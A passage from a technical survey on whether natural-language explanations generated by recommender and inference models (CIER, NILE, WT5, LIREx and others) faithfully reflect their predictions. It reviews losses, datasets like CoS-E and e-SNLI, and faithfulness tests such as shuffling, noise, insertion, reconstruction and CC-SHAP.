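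CIER's loss is the explanation loss plus 0.1 times the rating loss, with no term coupling the two. Human judges found more of its sentences coherent when the generator could see the rating than when it couldn't: 73.5% versus 69.5% on Yelp, 74.0% versus 60.5% on Amazon, and 87.0% versus 83.5% on TripAdvisor. The judges read about 100 sentences per dataset, so the Amazon gain barely exceeds the sampling error and the other two fall within it.

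Pan and Wei (2026), in *Curr-RLCER*, return to rewards. They train a 3-billion-parameter language model first to predict whether a user will like an item, then to predict the rating, and finally to explain it. In the last stage, a sentiment classifier *C* reads the explanation *E*, and part of the reward is

$$R_{\text{coherence}} = 1 - \frac{|C(E) - r|}{4}$$

Here *r* is the true rating, although the stated aim is to match the predicted one. If the true rating is five and the model predicts two, a very positive explanation still gets the full reward. The instruction in this stage is also to explain why the user "would enjoy this item", which is odd when the model predicts a low rating. The target explanations come from GPT-3.5-turbo, so this method no longer imitates human sentences directly.

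### The reviewer's reasons and the recommender's

A sentence that contradicts the predicted rating can hardly be a faithful explanation of it, so coherence with the rating is a reasonable minimum requirement. But coherence does not establish faithfulness, because a sentence such as "the rooms are small" fits any low rating, regardless of how the model arrived at it.

PETER+ computes the rating from the user and item IDs. The feature word comes later in the sequence, so it cannot affect the rating. It does affect the text, which mentions the supplied feature in 77% to 89% of cases. Replacing "rooms" with "pool" would therefore usually change the stated reason but not the predicted rating. The item's vector might still contain information about its rooms, learned from other reviews. But context prediction is the loss that puts such words into the vectors, and removing it did not make the ratings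 worse.

Xie, McAuley and Majumder (2022), in *On Faithfulness and Coherence of Language Explanations for Recommendation Systems*, tested how robust the link between text and rating is. Generated reviews generally matched the predicted ratings. They then took real four- and five-star reviews, used another model to reverse the sentiment, and measured how often the recommender assigned the original a higher probability than the reversed version. PETER did so in 60.3% of cases on Amazon, 47.3% on TripAdvisor and 49.4% on Yelp, where chance is 50%. The rewriting may have changed more than the sentiment, but a recommender that reliably represented the reasons for a good rating should have done better.

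Generated sentences also often fail to match the user's reasons. Kabongo and Guigue (2025), in *On the Factual Consistency of Text-based Explainable Recommendation Models*, split explanations into single claims and checked each against what the user had written about the item. For six systems, including PETER and CER, average precision ranged from 4% to 33%. This test is harsh, since a true claim counts as unsupported if the user did not mention it. *Beyond Factual Correctness* (2026) describes explanations that describe the item accurately but conflict with the user's tastes.

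Imitating reviews more accurately would not make the text faithful. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) argue that using reviews as explanations confuses the user's opinion with the system's reasoning. Their recommender predicts a positive, neutral or negative opinion from counts and ratings of needs and features mentioned in past reviews. SHAP, a standard attribution method, estimates how much each input contributed to the prediction, and a language model turns the largest contributions into a sentence. The predictions were about as accurate as PETER's. Although Sani and colleagues reject reviews as the standard for explanations, they score the content of their own explanations by whether they name the same needs and features as the user's review.

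Other researchers have made the text an input to the recommender. In *Towards Comprehensible Recommendation with Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), a language model writes reasons and is trained with the recommender's prediction scores as its reward. The recommender then takes the finished reasons as features. The text therefore has some influence on the prediction, but possibly for reasons a reader would not guess. *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* (2025), which also trains explanations to improve predictions, acknowledges that a useful explanation need not be faithful.

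*From Counterfactual Edits to Human Narratives* (2026) starts instead from changes to the input that alter the recommendation, and has a language model describe them. If deleting one old thriller from a user's history removed a recommended film from the list, the explanation could name that thriller, which the user's own review of the film would probably not mention.

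## Making the prediction depend on one explanation per label

A coupling term in the loss can make an explanation more likely to agree with a prediction. A more direct approach is to include the explanation in the classifier's input, so that the prediction can depend on it. CAGE (Commonsense Auto-Generated Explanation), a 2019 system, does this for multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. As Hase and colleagues describe it, one language model learns from human explanations to generate an explanation from a question and its answer options. A second model then receives the question and this explanation and chooses an answer. CAGE's developers reported a 10% improvement on the best earlier result. But because the second model still receives the question, it can choose an answer without using the explanation.

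### What the CoS-E explanations contain

CAGE learned from CoS-E (Common Sense Explanations), a dataset for which crowdworkers highlighted the relevant words in a question and then explained the correct answer. Automatic checks required at least four words and more than a copy of the question or an answer, but did not test whether the text made sense. In version 1.11, which has five answer options per question instead of three, many explanations are useless. Wiegreffe and Marasović report 529 copies of "rivers flow trough valleys", 134 of "health complications" and 522 variants of "this word is the most relevant". For example, "health complications" is the explanation for the answer "printer" to a question about what you fill with ink to print.

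In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted the 1,221 explanations in the development set by whether they leak the answer and whether they add background knowledge. They also trained a T5 model to answer the questions, giving it human explanations for 5% of the training questions. They then tested the model with the explanations in each group.

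| Type of explanation | Share of CoS-E (%) | T5 accuracy with it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks the answer, adds no knowledge | 44.80 | 89.03 |
| Leaks the answer and adds knowledge | 6.72 | 87.40 |
| Neither | 43.65 | 54.72 |
| Adds knowledge without leaking | 4.83 | 59.89 |

A T5 model that never used explanations answered 57.00% of all the questions correctly, so only the leaking explanations clearly helped. Sun and colleagues describe the last row as a 47% improvement, but their baseline for it is a model that was given explanations at test time without being trained on them. Those explanations lowered its accuracy on the full set from 57.00% to 46.11%. The last row also covers only 59 questions.

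Accuracy was even lower with generated explanations, at about 44% when Sun and colleagues trained and tested T5 with explanations from a generator trained on CoS-E. Evidently, not every model improves as CAGE did.

ECQA is a later set of explanations for the same questions as CoS-E. In a sample of 120 questions, annotators found background knowledge in 85.8% of ECQA explanations, compared with 30.0% for CoS-E. But ECQA explanations always discuss the correct option first. A T5 model trained with 5% of them reached 93.94% accuracy when the sentences were in their original order and 76.66% when Sun and colleagues shuffled them. The model therefore depended on the explanations, but partly on their sentence order rather than their reasoning.

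### Why explaining first may not help

*NILE* (Kumar and Talukdar, 2020) raises a similar objection to ExplainThenPredict. The first network in ExplainThenPredict has to explain the correct label, so it must infer that label before it can write the explanation. Explanations in e-SNLI also tend to follow templates specific to each label, such as "X is another form of Y" for entailment, so the second network only needs to recognise the template to predict the label.

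The second network still predicted neutral from the garbled firefighter sentence, which fits this account well. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that such explanations resemble ones written after the fact.

Their system, NILE (Natural-language Inference over Label-specific Explanations), instead generates one explanation for each label. Every sentence pair therefore comes with an entailment-style explanation, so the label can't be inferred from the presence of one.

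NILE has three generators, all versions of the language model GPT-2. Kumar and Talukdar trained each on the human explanations for a single label, using the ordinary explanation loss. In one test pair, whose correct label is contradiction, a child reaches up to touch the propeller of a parked plane, and the hypothesis is that a child is playing with a ball. The entailment generator produced "A propeller is a type of ball." The contradiction generator's explanation was that a child can't touch a propeller while playing with a ball, and the neutral generator's was that touching a propeller doesn't mean the child is playing with a ball.

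### How NILE scores the explanations

A classifier built on RoBERTa, which Kumar and Talukdar call the explanation processor, scores the three candidates. Let *c* be the sentence pair and $t_x$ the explanation for label *x*. Under the Independent rule, the processor reads the pair with one explanation at a time and gives it a score:

$$\ell_x = s(c, t_x)$$

The processor trains on the usual label loss. At test time, NILE outputs the label with the highest score and displays that label's explanation. Because the function *s* is the same for every label, a processor that ignored the explanations would give all three labels the same score and predict no better than chance.

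The Aggregate rule also uses evidence against an explanation. "A propeller is a type of ball" is a poor argument for entailment, and its falsity is some evidence for contradiction. The processor therefore gives each explanation two scores, $V_1$ for support and $V_2$ for evidence against it, and combines them:

$$\ell_{\text{entail}} = \log\big(e^{V_1(t_{\text{entail}})} + e^{V_2(t_{\text{contradict}})}\big)$$

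$$\ell_{\text{contradict}} = \log\big(e^{V_1(t_{\text{contradict}})} + e^{V_2(t_{\text{entail}})}\big)$$

$$\ell_{\text{neutral}} = V_1(t_{\text{neutral}})$$

The combined score is close to the larger of its two parts. If the contradiction explanation has weak support of 0.5 but the evidence against the entailment explanation is 3, the score for contradiction is about 3.08. Evidence against the neutral explanation is not used, because it does not favour either of the other labels.

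Kumar and Talukdar noticed that the processor could still cheat. Let $k(t)$ be the label that an explanation's style suggests, and let $g_x(c)$ be the score that an ordinary classifier would give label *x* from the sentence pair alone. The processor could learn

$$s(c, t) = g_{k(t)}(c)$$

The model scoring each label could use the explanation's wording only to identify the label, then ignore what the explanation says. It would be as accurate as an ordinary classifier.

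To prevent this, NILE's training data also includes negative explanations. For an entailment pair, the processor has to score the pair's own entailment explanation above two entailment explanations taken at random from other pairs. All three have the same style, so a processor that relied only on style would give them equal scores and fail. NILE's negatives are usually about something unrelated to the pair, which makes them easier to reject than the altered bird descriptions used to train the phrase-critic.

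### Shuffling and erasing the text

Kumar and Talukdar tested whether the negative explanations worked by replacing each explanation at test time with a random one written for the same label. They also ran an erasure test, a standard check for highlights, in which they removed either the explanations or the sentence pair. The table shows accuracy on the SNLI development set. Append, a third rule, gives the processor all three explanations at once.

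| Rule | Negative explanations in training | Normal (%) | Shuffled explanations (%) | Explanations only (%) | Sentence pair only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | No | 91.6 | 88.1 | 69.4 | 33.8 |
| Aggregate | No | 91.6 | 89.6 | 74.5 | 33.8 |
| Append | No | 91.7 | 88.5 | 72.9 | 91.2 |
| Independent | Yes | 91.3 | 35.3 | 46.1 | 33.8 |
| Aggregate | Yes | 91.2 | 31.6 | 40.7 | 33.8 |

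Trained without negatives, the Independent processor lost only 3.5 points of accuracy when its explanations were about other people and scenes, so it had evidently learned something close to the cheat. When it was trained with negatives, its accuracy on the same mismatched explanations fell to about chance.

In the erasure test, by contrast, the version without negatives looked more faithful on sufficiency, which measures whether the model can still predict the label from the explanation alone (69.4% versus 46.1%). The other half of the test, which removes the explanations, could not separate the two versions. The Independent and Aggregate rules cannot tell the labels apart without explanations, so both drop to 33.8% by design.

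The shuffling result is more convincing. A processor that checks whether an explanation fits the sentence pair should do badly without the pair, so a low sufficiency score is desirable here. Negative explanations make a low score more likely, because most are sensible sentences that are wrong only for that pair. Kumar and Talukdar conclude that tests of faithfulness need to be designed for the task. An experimenter who relied on erasure alone would have chosen the version whose predictions depend little on the content of its explanations.

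### The cost in accuracy

As a baseline, Kumar and Talukdar trained the same kind of classifier on the sentence pairs alone and displayed the generated explanation for the label it predicted. It reached 91.49% accuracy on the SNLI test set, compared with 90.73% for NILE with the Independent rule and negatives. The drop in accuracy is small but probably real. Over five training runs, the baseline averaged 91.77% on the development set (standard deviation 0.06) and NILE averaged 91.09% (standard deviation 0.19).

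On the first 100 test pairs, five annotators judged an average of 82.4 of NILE's explanations correct, and 81.4 of the baseline's. They could hardly have found a large difference, because both systems take their explanations from the same three generators. When both predict contradiction for the propeller pair, they display exactly the same sentence. In NILE that sentence helped determine the prediction, while the baseline's classifier never received it. No rating of the text could reveal this. (Hase and colleagues also object that the ratings concern the true label and not the model's behaviour.)

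The loss of accuracy is larger on unfamiliar text. On MultiNLI, without further training, NILE's accuracy was 72.91% and the baseline's was 79.29%. This is expected when predictions depend on explanations, since worse explanations lead to worse predictions. Annotators judged 45.67% of NILE's first 100 explanations correct, against 47.67% for the baseline and 22.67% for a version of ExplainThenPredict rebuilt with GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Since the baseline did at least as well as NILE, the advantage over ExplainThenPredict comes from the three generators and not from the way the processor uses their explanations. Kumar and Talukdar nevertheless present these results as evidence that NILE generalises better.

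A stricter version of NILE does not give the processor the sentence pair, so the prediction depends entirely on the three explanations. Its test accuracy was between 84.13% and 88.11%, depending on the scoring rule.

### Should a system generate false explanations?

*LIREx* (Zhao and Vydiswaran, 2020) objects that NILE's generators have to generate explanations for wrong labels, and therefore produce falsehoods. Its example is a contradiction explanation that a man playing the drums isn't playing a musical instrument. It also objects that each generator gives only one reason, when there may be several. If the premise has a man standing on a motorbike and the hypothesis has him sitting in a car, either "standing" or "motorbike" is enough for a contradiction.

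The LIREx system first highlights words in the hypothesis that might matter for each label. A single generator produces an explanation from each set of highlights, without the label as input. A standard classifier then selects one explanation, and a final classifier takes it as input along with the sentence pair. LIREx reached 91.87% on SNLI, 0.32 points above its own baseline, and was within 0.3 points of that baseline on MultiNLI.

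Zhao and Vydiswaran also trained their final classifier on NILE's explanations. When they replaced the selected explanation at test time with one chosen at random from the three, accuracy fell from 91.46% to 85.58%. With LIREx's own explanations, accuracy fell only from 91.80% to 91.55%. The larger drop is probably a sign, as they suggest, that NILE's explanations are more often spurious.

But it isn't clear that this robustness is good for faithfulness. NILE is supposed to generate bad arguments for wrong labels so that the processor can reject them. LIREx's three explanations often all support the correct label, so its final classifier has little to choose between. That classifier also scored 91.07% without explanations, only 0.8 points below its normal accuracy. This small drop mainly shows that the classifier rarely needs the explanations, though Zhao and Vydiswaran read it as evidence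 of faithfulness.

### What dependence on the text leaves open

Shuffling shows that NILE's processor needs explanations that belong to the sentence pair, but not that it uses their reasoning. A processor could give a very low score to any explanation that doesn't mention the same things as the pair, and otherwise use the earlier shortcut of inferring each explanation's label from its style and classifying the pair directly. It would use this shortcut on the propeller pair, because all three explanations mention a propeller. This processor would reject most negative explanations in training, and its accuracy would also collapse under shuffling.

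Kumar and Talukdar acknowledge that their fix might lead the system to learn other biases, and they consider the ease of testing for them NILE's main advantage. An experimenter could test whether NILE relies on an explanation's subject and style by keeping both but spoiling the reasoning, for example by changing "Child does not imply daughter" to "Child does not imply swing". If NILE still predicted neutral with the same confidence, its prediction would not depend on the reason it displayed.

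*FLamE* (Zhou, Zhang and Tan, 2023) reports a related test of a later system that also generates one explanation per label. GPT-3 writes the explanations, and a RoBERTa classifier uses them. With 16 training examples per class, the system reached 84.3% on e-SNLI, 5.7 points better than the best system without explanations. But in a small sample, only 45% of the explanations written for the correct label supported it, while 95% contained the right label cue, such as "not know" for neutral. When Zhou and colleagues changed the nouns and verbs but kept the cues, making the explanations irrelevant to the sentence pair, the classifier still made the same predictions.

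FLamE used no negative explanations. Its loss trains the classifier to output the true label whichever explanation accompanies the pair, so training does little to make it reject a bad explanation. The result is therefore better evidence about NILE without negatives than about the final version.

The displayed explanation would be incomplete even if the processor judged the reasoning well. Kumar and Talukdar expect the Independent score to represent how true an explanation is, but two of the explanations for the propeller pair are reasonable. For example, it is true that touching a propeller doesn't mean a child is playing with a ball. Truth alone therefore can't decide between neutral and contradiction, so the processor must also use something else, perhaps the style of the sentence.

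The prediction also depends on the explanations for the labels that are not chosen. If the contradiction explanation scores 2, the classifier predicts contradiction when the other two explanations score 1, but not when either scores 3. A user who sees only the highest-scoring explanation does not learn why the others scored lower.

### Making the generator respond to the label

NILE can compare explanations only if they differ from label to label, which it ensures by training a separate generator for each. A single generator that receives the label as input may ignore it. *Few Shot Rationale Generation using Self-Training with Dual Teachers* adds a loss term, called masked label regularisation, to discourage this. For an input *x*, a label *y* and a gold rationale *e*, the generator's loss is

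$$L = -\log p(e \mid x, y) - \lambda\, H(e \mid x, \text{mask})$$

The first term is the ordinary explanation loss. For the second, the training program replaces the label with a mask symbol and measures the entropy *H* of the generator's predictions for each word. The minus sign rewards high entropy, so training pushes these predictions to be as uncertain as possible when the label is masked. The weight λ is only 0.0001.

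A generator could lower this loss by learning to spread its probabilities whenever the label is masked, without making better use of real labels. An alternative loss avoids this by rewarding high entropy when the label is wrong instead of masked. It gave similar results but needed more computation because it has to be computed over several wrong labels.

The experiments used 100 labelled examples per class from e-SNLI, ECQA and ComVE, in which the model must identify which of two statements makes no sense. One T5 model learned to predict labels, and another, trained with the new loss, learned to explain them. These two teachers then labelled and explained the remaining training inputs, and a joint student model learned from the results. The table gives the percentage of test inputs for which a model generated a different explanation for every label.

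| Model | Masked label regularisation | e-SNLI | ComVE | ECQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation teacher | No | 97.8 | 69.9 | 95.3 |
| Explanation teacher | Yes | 99.4 | 84.8 | 96.8 |
| Joint student | No | 86.5 | 54.8 | 93.9 |
| Joint student | Yes | 95.7 | 74.7 | 95.8 |

The loss clearly made the text more responsive to the label, most of all on ComVE. But two explanations count as different even if they differ by only one word. And in NILE the text affects the label, whereas here only the label affects the text.

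A simulatability test of the student gave a less favourable result. With the new loss, the observer's gain in accuracy from reading the explanations rose slightly on ECQA (from 17.96 to 18.19 points) and ComVE (from 0.73 to 0.90), but fell on e-SNLI (from 6.01 to 4.54). The paper reports that the average rose from 7.62 to 7.88, but the three scores without the loss average 8.23, so the average fell. The paper suggests that the observer was already good at e-SNLI without explanations because T5's earlier training included similar tasks. That would leave less room for explanations to help with or without the new loss, so it doesn't explain why the score fell.

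## Testing T5 models that write the label and the explanation together

NILE uses three generators and another network to score their explanations. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020) uses a single network that writes the label and the explanation as one piece of text. This design is simple and accurate, but it does not ensure that the explanation describes how the model chose its label. Several groups have since used T5 models of this kind to work out how to test whether it does.

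### One output and one loss

T5 is a language model that handles every task by turning an input text into an output text. It classifies a negative film review, for example, by writing the word "negative". Narang and colleagues put the word "explain" in front of the input and trained T5 to write "negative explanation: the acting was terrible." They kept the usual loss function, cross-entropy on each word of the output.

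Leaving aside the fixed word "explanation:", the loss for a label *y* and a gold rationale $w_1, \dots, w_T$ is

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}, x, y)$$

WT5 is trained with the plain joint loss, except that the explanation depends on the label as well as the input. As in PredictAndExplain, this is the gold label during training and the model's own predicted label at test time. WT5 uses the same weights for both tasks, while PredictAndExplain had separate layers for them.

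Using a single output also fixes the balance between the two losses. Every word counts equally, so the label has the same weight as one word of the explanation. Wiegreffe and colleagues report that human explanations in e-SNLI average 12.4 words, so the label gets about 7.5% of the total weight, ignoring the fact that T5 splits some words into pieces. Weighting every word equally corresponds to α = 0.5 in PredictAndExplain's formula, slightly below the 0.6 that Camburu and colleagues chose.

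Narang and colleagues tested how many human explanations the model needs by keeping every label in e-SNLI but only 100 explanations. When an explanation was missing, the model learned to write the label alone, so labels made up more than 99% of the words it had to produce. This shifted nearly all the weight to the label, but the accuracy of the largest version, WT5-11B, stayed roughly constant. The label's small weight when training with all the explanations had therefore apparently done little harm. BLEU fell but stayed above the previous best score of 27.6.

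Smaller models may be more affected by learning to explain. Wiegreffe and colleagues used T5-Base, which has 220 million parameters instead of 11 billion. Learning to explain barely changed its accuracy on e-SNLI (90.95% without explanations, 90.81% with them), but lowered its accuracy from 69.16% to 64.84% on CoS-E v1.0, the version with three answer options. They did not try other weights for the label and explanation losses, so it isn't clear whether the balance between the two caused the drop.

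### Explanations that people rate above human ones

Narang and colleagues asked crowdworkers whether each explanation supported the label shown with it. Five workers judged each of 100 examples per dataset, and the majority answer was used. The workers accepted 90% of WT5-11B's explanations on e-SNLI, compared with 78% of the human ones. On CoS-E, where many human explanations are useless, they accepted 30% of the model's explanations and 16% of the human ones. Both differences are a little more than twice their standard error.

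Part of this success comes from imitating the dataset closely. WT5-11B's BLEU score on e-SNLI was 33.7, well above the crowdworkers' 22.5. On CoS-E, explanations that Narang and colleagues wrote scored 0.51, and WT5-11B's scored 5.17. They conclude that the model had probably learned incidental features of the human explanations in each dataset rather than become better than people at explaining.

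The model could also explain examples from a dataset that came without explanations. It trained on e-SNLI explanations and on MultiNLI labels alone, and workers accepted 82% of its explanations for MultiNLI. PredictAndExplain's explanations for MultiNLI had been mostly nonsense, although it had not trained on that dataset at all.

By 2020, a joint model could write plausible explanations. Narang and colleagues warn that this improves interpretability only superficially, because the model might generate a plausible explanation unrelated to how it reached its prediction.

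### Does the explanation indicate the label?

Wiegreffe and colleagues compared a joint T5-Base model with a pipeline of two T5 models that works like ExplainThenPredict. (On CoS-E, the pipeline's second model receives the answer options as well as the explanation.) They trained this model on human explanations, gave it explanations from each source, and recorded how often it predicted the correct label. They also trained a model that received the human explanation and the input together.

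| Dataset | Human explanation (%) | Human explanation and input (%) | Joint model's explanation (%) | Pipeline's explanation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 97.67 | 98.72 | 90.52 | 89.11 |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 84.84 | 90.42 | 62.00 | 53.47 |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 68.63 | 80.84 | 53.15 | 45.45 |

The joint model's explanations indicated the correct label more often, especially on CoS-E. This fits Kumar and Talukdar's objection to explaining first, since the joint model has already written its answer and can repeat it in the explanation. The scores for the joint model's explanations are also within three points of its label accuracy, which suggests that the explanations nearly always indicate the predicted label. Label leakage alone could produce this result, so it is weak evidence of the model's reasons for its predictions.

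The table also tests an assumption behind pipelines, that an explanation contains everything needed to choose the label. Adding the input to the human explanation raised accuracy by 1.05 points on e-SNLI, 5.58 on CoS-E v1.0 and 12.21 on CoS-E v1.11. One CoS-E question asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, with the options "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human explanation is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. A model given only this explanation and the options has to choose without knowing the question.

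On e-SNLI the input adds little, probably because workers had to write explanations that made sense on their own. Some of the 12.21 points on v1.11 must come from that version's many worthless explanations, which leave only the question as useful information. The 5.58 points on v1.0 better indicate how much a reasonable explanation leaves out.

A pipeline therefore makes the label depend on the explanation, but the explanation often lacks information that the label should depend on. The joint model avoids this problem and is more accurate, by 1.70 points on e-SNLI and 11.37 on CoS-E v1.0. However, it writes the label first, so the label can't depend on the explanation. Any connection between the two has to come from shared processing of the input, and Wiegreffe and colleagues devised two tests for such a connection.

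### Adding noise to the input

T5 converts each piece of the input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. For the noise test, Wiegreffe and colleagues added random values to every embedding at test time, gradually increasing the variance of those values. If a given level of noise ruins the explanation but not the label, or the reverse, they conclude that the model can't be producing the two by strongly connected processes.

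They measured label accuracy and how often the label changed. To score the explanations, they trained one model to predict the correct label from the input and a human explanation, and another to predict it from the input alone. The quality score is the first model's accuracy when given generated explanations, minus the second model's accuracy. Even without noise, this score was negative for the joint model (−6.21 points on CoS-E v1.0), because its explanations often support a wrong answer. A faithful explanation of a wrong prediction would also lower the score, so the useful measure is how the score changes with noise.

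On CoS-E v1.0, label accuracy fell most steeply between variances of 15 and 20, and explanation quality was lowest at 20. For the hamburger question, the model still answered "have fun" at a variance of 15 and gave a sensible explanation. At 20, it wrote no valid answer, and its explanation was "a hamburger is a hamburger". At 25, it produced mostly quotation marks. Results on the other datasets supported the same conclusion.

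This is weaker evidence than it seems, because enough noise destroys the input for any task. Two separate T5 models, one trained only on labels and the other only on explanations, might well break down at about the same noise variance. Testing such a pair would have shown how much of the agreement comes from sharing a network. The output format also weakens the evidence, because a single formatting failure can spoil both measurements. When a noisy output lacks the word "explanation:", Wiegreffe and colleagues can't tell where the label ends, so they count the label as wrong.

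### Removing the words that matter

The attribution test asks whether the same input words matter for both outputs. Let $x_i$ be the embedding of input word *i*, $\ell_y$ the model's score for the label it wrote, and $\ell_t$ its score for word *t* of the explanation. The importance of the input word for each output is

$$a_i^{\text{label}} = \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_y}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_1, \qquad a_i^{\text{explanation}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left\lVert \frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial x_i} \right\rVert_1$$

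The derivative describes how much the score would change if the embedding changed slightly, and the double bars denote the sum of the absolute values of the derivative's components.

Wiegreffe and colleagues masked the most important 10%, 20% or 30% of words in every example, then retrained the model on the masked data. Without retraining, performance might fall only because the model had not been trained on inputs with so many masked words. As a baseline, they masked the same share of words at random.

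They first confirmed that masking the words most important for the label hurt label accuracy more than random masking did, and that the same held for the explanation and its most important words. They then tested whether masking the words most important for one output hurt the other. Masking the explanation's most important words hurt label accuracy more than random masking did, though less than masking the label's most important words. Masking the label's most important words also hurt the explanations. This was true of all three datasets.

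A pair of separate models might pass this test too. "Mother" and "daughter" matter more than "a" and "with" for almost any task involving the swing pair, so we should expect the important words to overlap. The test was also easy to pass, since a clear effect in either direction would have been enough. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) criticises the loose thresholds in both tests and the lack of justification for several design choices.

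Wiegreffe and colleagues describe passing both tests as necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. Suppose a model labels the swing pair neutral only because the hypothesis contains the word "mother", then writes that "woman" does not imply "mother". The label and the explanation both depend on "mother", and noise that hides the word would disrupt them both, so the model could pass the tests even though its explanation misstates why it chose the label.

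### Inserting a word that changes the prediction

In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023) tested individual explanations instead. They inserted a word or short phrase into the input and ran the model again. If the prediction changed but the new explanation didn't mention the inserted text, they counted the explanation as unfaithful.

In one e-SNLI pair, the premise describes a man in a black suit playing an instrument, and the hypothesis is "A tall person in a suit." The model predicted neutral. Changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" switched the prediction to contradiction, which is reasonable, but the model's explanation, "A man is not a tall person," doesn't mention "blue."

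They found these insertions in two ways. First, they put random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. Second, they trained another T5 model, the editor, to fill gaps in an input so that the text fits a given label, and then gave it a label other than the predicted one. Each method tried four candidates at each of four positions.

The experiments tested four arrangements of T5-Base. Two are joint models that write both the label and the explanation, and only one of them conditions the explanation on the predicted label, as WT5 does. The other two arrangements use one model to write explanations and a second to predict the label from the input and the explanations. The first model writes either one explanation per input or, as in NILE, one for every possible label. The datasets were e-SNLI, CoS-E and ComVE, where the task is to identify the nonsensical statement.

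The table gives the percentage of all test inputs for which at least one insertion exposed a failure. The last two columns are for the reconstruction test, described below.

| Model | Insertion, e-SNLI | Insertion, CoS-E | Insertion, ComVE | Reconstruction, e-SNLI | Reconstruction, ComVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, explanation uses the label | 31.05 | 48.62 | 42.90 | 7.8 | 40.3 |
| Joint, explanation does not use the label | 34.63 | 51.06 | 48.20 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
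| Separate, one explanation per label | 37.04 | 52.02 | 51.90 | 9.3 | 28.5 |
| Separate, one explanation | 35.63 | 59.04 | 48.70 | 9.7 | 22.7 |

An input counts as a failure if any one of up to 32 insertions succeeds, so more attempts would raise these percentages. The denominator also includes inputs whose prediction never changed, although these inputs provide no evidence either way. The percentages therefore do not estimate how many explanations are unfaithful. Among inputs whose prediction did change, the failure rate for the WT5-style model was 48.63% on e-SNLI, 85.58% on CoS-E and 73.84% on ComVE.

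A faithful explanation might also fail the test. Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge that an inserted word could shift the model's attention to another part of the input, which the explanation might then describe correctly. They expect this to be rare, and they argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway, because inserting it changed the prediction. This argument seems fair for "blue suit" but is less convincing for random insertions such as "Nobody ardently hates paying taxes", where the odd sentence may just confuse the model.

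### Rebuilding the input from the stated reasons

The reconstruction test turns the explanation into a new input. If the stated reasons were enough to produce the prediction, the model should make the same prediction from them alone.

For e-SNLI, Atanasova and colleagues used the templates that many explanations follow to turn explanations into new inputs. In one example, the premise describes people talking outside a building, and the hypothesis is that they are having a chat before going into work. The model predicted neutral and explained that "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." The test then used "People are talking" as the new premise and "They are having a chat" as the new hypothesis. This time the model predicted entailment, explaining that one sentence rephrases the other.

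For ComVE, they replaced the sensible statement with the model's explanation. When the model had to choose between "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks", it correctly rejected the second and explained that "Monkeys have short necks." But when that explanation replaced the statement about giraffes, the model rejected it and explained that "Monkeys have long necks."

The e-SNLI failure rates of 8% to 10% look low partly because the method could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs. Of those it could rebuild, 17% to 24% failed. The method could rebuild every ComVE input, and 23% to 40% of them failed.

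The WT5-style model had the lowest failure rate for insertions on all three datasets, but the highest for reconstruction on ComVE. Atanasova and colleagues conclude that no arrangement is consistently more faithful. Their results don't support Camburu and colleagues' suggestion that ExplainThenPredict's explanations are more faithful because the model writes them before the label.

The reconstruction test also assumes that faithful explanations are complete. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that even human explanations often leave out necessary information, at least on CoS-E. A model might state one of its real reasons, omit another, and fail the test. The monkey example is harder to reconcile with faithfulness, since the model rejected its own explanation as nonsense. But its decisions may have been unstable, as with the contradictory snowboarding explanations. If so, each explanation could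 accurately describe the decision it accompanied.

### Is this faithfulness or only consistency?

Parcalabescu and Frank object that all these tests measure self-consistency, because they compare a model's outputs with one another without examining how the model computes them. A network could give consistent answers even if it used entirely separate parts for predicting and explaining, and it could contradict itself even if it used the same parts for both.

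The objection applies mainly to models that pass the test. If adding "blue" changes a prediction, the experimenter knows that the word influenced it, without looking inside the model. An explanation that leaves out "blue" therefore omits a real influence, whatever we call the test. But a model that mentions every such word may still misdescribe how those words affected its predictions.

Parcalabescu and Frank also ran eight existing tests on 11 language models and found that the tests disagreed widely. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. Some of this gap is expected, because the 65% is for explanations written after the answer and the 1% is for reasoning written before it. GPT-2's results are more worrying. On e-SNLI it scored 100% on two tests of its reasoning and 0% on three others, because it hardly ever changed its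 answer, however the experimenters altered the text. This counts as a pass on some tests and a failure on others.

Their alternative, CC-SHAP, resembles the attribution test but doesn't require retraining. It uses SHAP to estimate each input word's contribution, hiding different combinations of words and measuring the effect on the output. Let *P* be the list of contributions to the prediction and *E* the list of average contributions to the words of the explanation. The score is the cosine similarity between them:

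$$\text{CC-SHAP} = \frac{P \cdot E}{\lVert P \rVert\, \lVert E \rVert}$$

The score is 1 if the input words contribute in the same proportions to both outputs, and around 0 if the contributions are unrelated. For explanations written after the answer on e-SNLI, no model averaged above 0.18. If these scores are taken at face value, the models used the input quite differently when predicting and when explaining. Parcalabescu and Frank concede that this score too measures self-consistency, although it comes closer to the model's internal workings. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) examines those workings more directly by replacing SHAP with activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes.

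Researchers can also judge a test by trying it on models whose reasons they have set in advance. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, edited one copy of a model to treat Rihanna as a researcher and another to treat her as a lawyer. Both should answer "no" when asked whether she is a singer, but "she is a researcher" is a faithful explanation only for the first copy. A good test should score the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one, which random scores would do half the time.

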